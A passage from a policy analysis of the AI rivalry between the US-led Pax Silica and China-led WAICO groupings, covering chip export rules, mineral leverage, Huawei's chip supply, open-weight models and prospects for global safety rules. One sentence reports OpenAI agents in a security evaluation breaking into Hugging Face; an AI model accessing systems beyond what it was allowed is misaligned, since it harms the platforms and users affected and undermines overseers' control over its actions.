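Southeast Asia is split between the two groupings. Seven ASEAN members are in WAICO, Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, and only Thailand and Timor-Leste are in neither. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) argues that the region can keep working with both powers but needs to organize itself better first. This seems right, since Washington would find it harder to press eleven governments with a common position than each one alone. Siding with the United States can also be unpopular at home. Protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August, a day before Reuters reported the draft letter.

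**The United Arab Emirates** has gone furthest toward the American side. G42, the country's leading AI company, removed Huawei hardware from its systems as it moved closer to the United States. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the number Kazakhstan hopes to install at Ekibastuz.

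The UAE joined Pax Silica two months later and has stayed out of WAICO, but it has not cut itself off from Chinese AI. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open weights. Washington still approved the chips that November.

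## What each power can give or withhold

The United Arab Emirates received American chips while one of its companies was building on Chinese models, so a country can combine the two powers' technology if Washington trusts it. How many other countries can do this depends on who controls each layer of the AI supply chain and how quickly a country could replace a supplier that cut it off. The United States' control is strongest over chips and China's over minerals. Both have less control over models, data centres and money, although a country that rents a model or computing power can lose access overnight.

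### Minerals

China's strength is in refining minerals. Many countries mine ores, but few turn them into metals pure enough for chips or magnets. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China was the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. Its share is around 90% for rare earths and even higher for gallium.

China controls exports of some critical minerals through licences, much as the United States does with chips. The seller applies to China's commerce ministry and must state who will use the material and for what. China introduced licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024 and began requiring licences for seven rare earths in April 2025. Within two months, Ford and Suzuki had stopped some production because they could not get enough rare-earth magnets.

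In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They would have covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and officials would have reviewed each sale intended for the most advanced chips. In November, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China suspended these rules for a year but kept the April licence requirements.

This leverage works mainly on manufacturing countries. Senegal and Laos buy almost no gallium, so it would hardly affect them if China refused to sell it to them. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States buy a lot of these materials, directly or inside components, and all four are in Pax Silica. China can therefore use minerals to make the coalition's core members more cautious, but not to get a small country to leave. It has even less leverage over a country like Kazakhstan, which sells minerals itself.

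Switching suppliers is slow. China held up rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by financing an Australian producer, building stockpiles and finding ways to use less, but needed more than a decade to cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. A new gallium producer also usually needs to attach its plant to a large alumina refinery, because refiners extract gallium as a by-product of making aluminium.

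The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, so a government can store a year's supply fairly cheaply. Keeping a new refinery in business is harder, because Chinese producers can undercut its prices until it closes. In July 2025, the US Defense Department addressed this problem for MP Materials, an American rare earth company, by guaranteeing it a minimum price.

### How the United States licenses chips

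The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may buy advanced American chips. Its rules cover chips shipped from the United States, resold between foreign countries, or made in foreign factories with American technology. BIS can therefore control Nvidia chips that have never been in the United States.

US licensing rules for advanced chips depend first on the buyer's location. Exporters have needed a licence since October 2023 to ship these chips to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, according to Freifeld's *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*. BIS later let data centres apply for "Validated End User" status, which allows them to receive chips under a general authorization, so their American suppliers do not need individual licences.

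The controls also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for these chips wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by opening an office in Malaysia and buying the chips there.

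The United States can ease access to AI chips, as it did for the UAE. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries with much lighter export controls, including Japan and most of NATO, and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists among the reasons the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

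BIS did not mention Pax Silica, which the UAE had joined in January. The UAE seems to have got its chips through a bilateral deal that few other countries could afford. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the approval covers only approved entities, not every buyer in the country. BIS could presumably remove a company from the approved list without changing its policy towards the UAE.

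### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy American chips could usually rent them. BIS concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This is why Chinese customers could legally use American chips in Johor.

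A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

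"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is plenty for a company with a modest number of users, but developers of leading models train them on tens of thousands of chips or more.

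The rule adds up linked data centres that work as a unit, so operators can't stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. It also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule forces a clearer choice than the draft letter does. A data centre operator in Malaysia must choose between large Chinese tenants and a secure supply of American chips, unless BIS grants a licence that allows both. Companies rather than governments face this choice, and WAICO membership does not affect it. An operator could also use separate facilities for Chinese and other customers, which Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider.

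The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are in WAICO. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the day BIS announced the rule. Thailand is in neither group. BIS cited the risk that buyers in these countries would divert chips, which explains the list much better than the countries' loyalties do.

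Qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those five countries, subject to reporting. The easiest way for Indonesia or Brazil to get more computing power may therefore be to let an American company build and own the data centre. The country would get the chips, but the company would answer to both the US and local governments.

The rule may also slow Chinese companies' development of new models, since ByteDance and others use data centres in Malaysia. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

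### China's supply of chips

A country that loses access to American chips would probably turn to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia at scale, as its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026).

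They found that Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI, the research group that Cottier and Bye write for, projects in its directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

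The gap in total production is bigger. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. A major constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, unless it found memory elsewhere.

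Chinese customers also want more of these chips than Huawei can make. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in a media briefing that the company was far from meeting demand at home and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to a summary in Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Quoted prices for one of its newest chips had risen by 20% to 50% in two months.

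Huawei's plans for foreign customers changed several times in 2026. In June it was considering Ascend chips for Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). By September it had shelved a global rollout because of domestic demand, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). On 30 November it began renting clusters of its Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

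These reports are easier to reconcile if Huawei prefers renting to selling. When it rents out a cluster, it keeps the scarce chips and can rent them to other customers later. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) describes notable foreign demand, partly for geopolitical reasons and partly because customers want a second supplier.

The amounts are still small. A cluster that opened in southern China in November to serve foreign customers cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, that would buy the equivalent of roughly 1,900 H100s. Kazakhstan alone hopes to install 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. Using such a cluster also conflicts with the goal of digital sovereignty, because the customer would send its data to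 China and rely on a service that Beijing could order Huawei to end.

### Can users switch between chips?

Software used to be a large part of the reason customers stayed with Nvidia, because developers had written most AI programs for its chips and moving to another brand could take months. Switching is getting easier. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

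In a two-hour sample, the system wrote about 138 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second for each stream, much faster than people read. Most of the input came from a cache of earlier work, so a ministry with more varied requests might see slower responses. DeepSeek also published the code for others to use, and the code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's. Huxiu adds that other DeepSeek tools let developers use one programming interface for both brands.

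This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run a capable model for many users. Training a leading model is harder, since thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. But most WAICO members only need to run models, so their main problem with Huawei is getting enough chips.

American restrictions also give companies a reason to solve the remaining problems. Nvidia warned investors in August that its difficulty selling to Chinese data centres was helping competitors gain customers and developers, according to Huxiu. If the United States refused chips to many more countries, it would increase their demand for Chinese alternatives.

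For now, the United States can discourage companies from switching to Huawei's chips. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A company that also buys from Nvidia has good reason to take that warning seriously.

### Data centres and money

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2026, and China more than 24. It puts the rest of the Asia-Pacific region at about 15 gigawatts, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14, and Latin America at about two. By these estimates, the two powers will have more than 70% of the total. The figures include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI, and other published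 estimates for China vary by a factor of 15.

A data centre on a country's own soil is harder for a foreign government to withhold than a chip. The host controls the land, the permits and usually the electricity, and a finished building can't be moved. But the building is useful for AI only as long as its owner can fill it with chips and replace them every few years.

Countries can get financing from more places than they can get chips. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered a programme to help finance packages of American chips, cloud services and models for foreign buyers. Chinese state banks also lend for digital infrastructure, though they often expect the borrower to hire Chinese contractors. A country can also raise money from Gulf investment funds, private lenders or its own taxpayers.

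Neither government is likely to pay for a large site on its own. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far, about 25 times the amount the State Department announced for the Pax Silica Fund. Private investors therefore matter more than official ones, and they want to know that the chips will arrive. The United States can stop a $10 billion project by leaving investors unsure whether it will license the chips.

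A government can switch lenders fairly easily before it signs a contract, but doing so is much harder afterwards. A half-finished data centre earns nothing, so a lender that withholds the next payment has strong leverage over the government, even if it supplied only part of the money.

### Chinese models and their American rivals

Chinese open-weight models are popular because they are good, cheap to run and free to modify. According to Chatham House, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models in August 2026, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. The text it produced also cost users much less than text from the leading American models.

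Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly one billion times. Downloads are an imperfect measure of influence, since one company may download the same model hundreds of times for different machines, and many people download a model and never use it. Even so, many developers probably know how to work with Qwen.

The best closed models still led in August, when the only two models ahead of Kimi K3 on the Vals Index were closed, but the gap seems fairly small. Alicia García Herrero writes in the CEIAS collection that Kimi K3 and other recent releases show that Chinese systems can approach the quality of the leading models.

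A country that lost access to new Chinese models could download an American one instead. Chatham House reports that Nvidia has launched an open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for lower American barriers to open-source AI. If the American model were weaker, switching would hurt a software company in a competitive market, but a ministry that uses AI to summarize documents might barely notice.

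A government that switches to another AI model has to test it in the local language, repeat any extra training and check that it works with its other software. This could take months if many of its services are built on Qwen. The work of switching gives China some influence, but much less than a chip supplier has, because the replacement model is free and needs no licence from Beijing.

China's approach may also be hard to sustain because, as García Herrero argues, open weights bring users but little profit. She adds that Chinese AI companies remain unattractive to investors despite technical breakthroughs, and may eventually lack the money to compete. If she is right, they will need state support, another source of income such as hosting, or a return to closed models.

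There is some evidence against this argument. A developer can give away its weights and still charge most customers, because they do not want to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves. But other companies can host the same weights and undercut the developer, so the argument is still strong, particularly for companies that only develop models.

### Could either government cut off a model?

The developer of a closed model can block a customer within minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer service in Russia, Iran or Cuba. For those WAICO members, Chinese open-weight models are nearly the only good option.

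In June the US government showed that it could also restrict access by order, when it required Anthropic to seek permission for foreign access to its models. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS describes the licensing as brief and argues that such rapidly changing policies could make China look like the more stable and predictable partner. A government whose access was interrupted once, even for a few days, would reasonably want a model it could run itself.

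According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed a formal US control on AI model weights, a classification that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The classification covered certain advanced closed models and exempted weights that anyone could download.

No government can recall weights that users have downloaded, because the developer has no technical connection to those copies. Beijing's discussions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about foreign downloads therefore concern future models. The talks had led to no publicly known restriction by early December. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was among the latest open-weight releases when Everlyn and colleagues wrote in late September.

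A limit on foreigners' access alone would be hard to enforce. If people in China could still download a model's weights, any one of them could send a copy abroad, where it would spread within hours. The developer would probably have to stop publishing the weights and offer only a hosted service, which would also hurt Chinese companies that build on free models.

A limit would also undermine what China has offered other countries. Xi opened the Shanghai conference by calling open-source AI a "historic opportunity", and closing the models a few months later would be awkward. Beijing might still do it if it decided a model was too useful to foreign militaries, or if its developers badly needed the income. The talks suggest that Chinese officials take the possibility seriously.

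### A ministry with a Chinese model and American chips

Suppose a health ministry in a WAICO country wants to run Kimi K3 to help clinics with paperwork. It downloads the weights and installs them on two servers in a local data centre, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Together the chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a compressed copy of the model and the text its users send.

The ministry may need an American licence to get the servers, depending on the country. Once they are running, the position is as follows:

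| Part of the system | Who could interrupt it | What the ministry would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | No foreign government | The current model, for as long as it wants |
| Future versions of Kimi | China's government or Moonshot AI | The current model, or an American open-weight one |
| Installed chips | No foreign government, as far as is known | Working servers until they wear out |
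| Extra chips, replacements and software updates | The United States | The current servers, with a growing risk of faults |
| Building and electricity | The host government or the data centre's owner | Copies of the weights to use elsewhere |

The row on installed chips relies partly on Nvidia's own claim, made in August 2025, that its chips have no remote off switch. American politicians have proposed requiring chips to report their location, which would make diverted chips easier to find but would not necessarily let Washington turn them off.

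The remote-use rule would not affect the ministry directly. It applies to data centres that supply computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, whatever models run there. Sixteen H200s are also only about 2% of the threshold. But if the data centre's owner rented another 1,000 to a Chinese company without a licence, the United States could restrict the owner's future supply, and the ministry would have trouble expanding there.

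In this arrangement, neither power could stop the service immediately. The United States could make it decline over several years by refusing new chips. China could leave it with an ageing model, but the ministry could replace that model in a few weeks. The ministry would have time to find another supplier in either case, and neither threat gives it much reason to leave WAICO or stay out of Pax Silica.

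The ministry would be much more exposed if it rented access to a model. Washington or the developer could cut off its access to a closed American model the day either decided to. Beijing could do the same if the ministry used Kimi on a Huawei cluster in China, even though the model is open. But the ministry could recover faster from losing Kimi if it kept its own copy of the weights and had somewhere else to run them.

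A country's exposure to American pressure grows with the size of its project. A government can buy sixteen chips once, use them for years and replace them with Huawei chips if necessary. A site with 100,000 chips needs repeated American approvals, billions of dollars from investors and a steady supply of replacements, and Huawei could not spare a comparable supply. The United States could therefore make a country choose sides over a project of that size.

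## What the division does to common rules for AI

The United States and China can still sign the same document on AI. In February 2026 both joined the New Delhi Declaration, which has more than 80 signatories, including Russia, Iran and the European Union, according to MeriTalk. The declaration is non-binding and covers seven broad themes, such as economic growth, skills and trusted AI, so neither country had to give up much to sign it.

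No treaty regulates AI worldwide. Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, writes (2026) that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a general treaty. The rivalry could make a set of common rules harder to write, but there was no existing set for it to break up.

### Digital sovereignty and its critics

China first set out its principle for AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI products and services, as Stanciuc notes. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China took to the UN in July 2026, turns this duty of suppliers into a right of buyers. It states that each country may choose its own path of development and its own AI products, and that "no country should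 be forced to take sides". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the paper three weeks before Reuters reported the American draft letter.

*China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents digital sovereignty as the next step after cyber sovereignty, the older Chinese principle that each state governs the internet within its borders. China has used cyber sovereignty to defend its blocking of foreign websites. Digital sovereignty also helps Chinese companies, since governments that are free to choose their technology can buy it from Huawei.

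Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that China's model of digital governance is "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". In practice, Caster writes, this means deferring to state control of information and treating authoritarian technology as a legitimate alternative to rights-based systems. Caster also writes that China prefers UN processes run by governments to those where companies and campaigners also take part, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

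China's own texts support part of this criticism. The position paper does not mention human rights, and neither does *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026) found the same gap in public statements about WAICO. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

Defenders of the principle reply that countries differ and should be free to choose their own path. A Chinese scholar quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) says that efforts to give AI good values should deal with universal technical risks without "enforcing a singular ideological template". A model trained mostly on American text may bring American assumptions about family or religion to users in Indonesia or Kenya, and their governments can reasonably want alternatives.

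But the reply doesn't answer Caster's objection, which is about what governments do to their own citizens. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid subjects such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users abroad can retrain an open-weight model to discuss these subjects, as the American company Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model in 2025. But a government can also retrain the model to avoid discussing its own past, and digital sovereignty gives its citizens no grounds to object.

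The principle of non-interference also makes safety rules harder to enforce. If a state alone decides how to develop AI, outside inspectors need its consent to examine its models or data centres. Most treaties also require consent, and states do sometimes agree to inspections, but a government that has made non-interference its main principle will probably agree to fewer.

### The American position

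American officials object to international rules mainly because they think regulation slows innovation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

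The United States took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, the first AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. It sent White House adviser Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Washington offers trusted supply chains instead of common rules. A country that buys its chips, networks and models from reliable partners has less reason to fear spying, sabotage or a sudden cut-off. But a trusted company can still release a model that helps someone build a weapon or that acts against its operator's instructions.

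The American approach to these risks at home is largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and, as Tanner and colleagues point out, does not specify what officials should evaluate in that time. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In September, Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

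Washington has been much stricter about foreign users. Ten days after the executive order, it required Anthropic to seek permission for foreign access to its models. Participants in a July discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues said that many Pax Silica signatories have since wanted reassurance that they will keep access to leading American models. Without agreed rules, one government can decide alone when a model is too dangerous to export, which gives America's partners their own reason to want such rules.

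### What the two groupings do about safety

The WAICO agreement lists safety among the organization's purposes. In Magliveras' article-by-article summary, Article 2 commits members to address AI risks collectively and to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. None of the functions in Article 3 is to test models, collect incident reports or limit dangerous capabilities. The closest function is to align governance rules and technical standards, which could cover a common safety test if members wanted one. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons.

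Chinese leaders have gone further in speeches and statements than in the treaty. In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". At the end of the speech, he said that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", probably a complaint about American chip controls.

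Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls on leading developers to equip their models with "necessary guardrails". It says AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, need clear limits on their authority and a way to trace their actions. It also calls for global crisis-management mechanisms against misuse by terrorists and criminals. But a chair's statement is usually the host's own summary, so the governments at the conference may not have agreed to any of this.

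The most useful Chinese proposal, made in the position paper, is for global standards and a global system for testing large models and rating their risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, took a practical step in July by inviting organizations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models.

Pax Silica's security work aims to protect supply chains and keep sensitive technology from unauthorized buyers. Neither the coalition nor the San Francisco Declaration is known to provide for safety tests or incident reports, and the AI Opportunity Statement calls for lighter regulation. Export controls do limit some developers' computing power, but they depend on where a company is based. Chinese companies need a licence for the chips to train a model and American companies do not, regardless of how dangerous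 the model is.

| Safety measure | WAICO agreement | Chinese proposals outside the agreement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Not among its functions | Global standards for testing and rating large models | None known |
| Reporting incidents | Not among its functions | Early warning and emergency response | None known |
| Limiting dangerous capabilities | Not among its functions | Guardrails fitted by developers, and human control | None known, though members' export controls limit access to chips |

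In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, including many Chinese open-weight ones. Governments on both sides use models from the platform, so both had an interest in a fast, reliable account of what the agents had accessed, but neither grouping is known to have a channel for sharing one.

Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require incident reporting. Participants in the July discussion warned that differences in method could make reports from different places hard to compare, and noted that California and New York had coordinated on how to define an AI incident. Governments in rival groupings will find such coordination harder than two American states did.

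WAICO could take up some of this work fairly soon. According to Magliveras, the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so one more could be enough after China's and Russia's. But an organization with three members would have little authority to set a global test.

### UN and French efforts to bridge the gap

António Guterres has tried to work with both sides while keeping the UN at the centre. He attended the WAICO signing, and at the conference the next day he called for mutually recognized standards that would cover model testing, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Under such standards, a model that passed a test in one country would not have to repeat it in another. Ludovika observes that Guterres did not explicitly endorse WAICO.

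On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

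The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is close to what China's position paper says about testing. In the chair's statement, China also supports a central role for the UN, but it has not said whether independent overseers could examine Chinese models.

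The timetable looks very optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to persuade governments to negotiate. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a three-year term, but its co-chairs have declined to recommend policies because they think doing so would politicize its evidence.

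France led a smaller effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be valuable, because the companies that build leading models usually learn about failures first and can warn others without waiting for a treaty.

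China and the United States still meet in some older forums. At an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu, China, in July, members pledged to exchange experience and promote innovation, according to APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). As in New Delhi, the text they agreed on required little of them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the computing power behind advanced AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel found the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. The other 37 signatories of the WAICO agreement would add little to a deal on how developers train the largest models, though their cooperation would matter for rules on how people use AI.

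American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres made the same point to the Security Council two years later. The US-China commitment is narrow and has no means of verification, but it shows that the two governments can agree when both see the danger and neither has to reveal how its systems work.

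Some people in China want more such contact. Stanciuc cites a South China Morning Post report on an August call for China to avoid an "us or them" split with the United States over AI governance. The same month, Cai (2026) argued in *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* that the two countries could expand their communication channels to reduce shared risks. Cai works at Fudan University and wrote in the state newspaper China Daily, so Beijing evidently allows people to argue this publicly.

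Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would produce much of substance without American and Chinese cooperation on specific issues. They suggested cooperation on how to respond when something goes wrong with an open-weight model and how to report risks that could spread through the financial system. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) also favour cooperation in particular fields over one comprehensive agreement.

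Sharing warnings about open-weight models seems promising. If users discovered that a popular Chinese model gave detailed help with attacks on power grids, the developer couldn't recall the copies, but a quick warning would let grid operators in the US and elsewhere fix the weaknesses those attacks exploit. China would want the same warning about an American model. Neither government would have to disclose how it trains its models or accept foreign inspectors.

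### Do rival groupings make a safety agreement harder?

Those who think so can point first to regulatory arbitrage, in which developers move to wherever the rules are weakest. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) lists this among the dangers of fragmented regulation, along with conflicting requirements for companies and gaps that no regulator covers. Competition between blocs adds to the danger because a government that imposes a costly test may worry that the other bloc will attract its companies or overtake them.

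Some participants in the July discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. The draft letter would make this worse if Washington enforced it. A Pax Silica member that joined a WAICO working group on model testing might be accused of disloyalty, even if the group did useful technical work. Participants also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, which would make it hard to apply one safety test to both countries' products.

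The opposing view is that the groupings, especially WAICO, give more states a say. Yang (2026), in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, quotes experts who say China's initiatives give developing countries a greater voice in AI rules. The article first appeared in China Daily, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting China. Völkerrechtsblog argues that equal votes in a treaty organization would give poorer states leverage they lack when a few rich countries write the rules. WAICO's members decide by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, so China has no formal veto.

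Giving governments more say would not necessarily increase attention to safety. The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, and governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's priorities are close to those of the governments, and a larger role for its members would probably bring more demands for training and computing power before stricter tests.

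Those demands could still form part of a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. In Barbados, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Poorer countries might accept common safety rules in return for similar access to chips. But the United States and its partners control most of the chips and do not belong to WAICO, so WAICO's members would have to negotiate with countries outside the organization to get them.

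The groupings seem to make a safety agreement somewhat harder to reach, but they are not the main obstacle. Kratsios rejected international control ten months before WAICO existed, and China adopted its sovereignty principle two years before Pax Silica. Without the groupings, the United States would still oppose binding rules and China would still resist outside inspection.

WAICO's member governments could make some progress without American consent by agreeing to buy only AI systems that have passed the same independent safety test. Chinese developers want those contracts, so they would have a reason to fix models whose safeguards are easy to bypass. The rule would not cover private users who download the weights for free, and the members would need testers whom China does not control. But it would fit digital sovereignty as China defines it, since each country would be choosing its own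 products.
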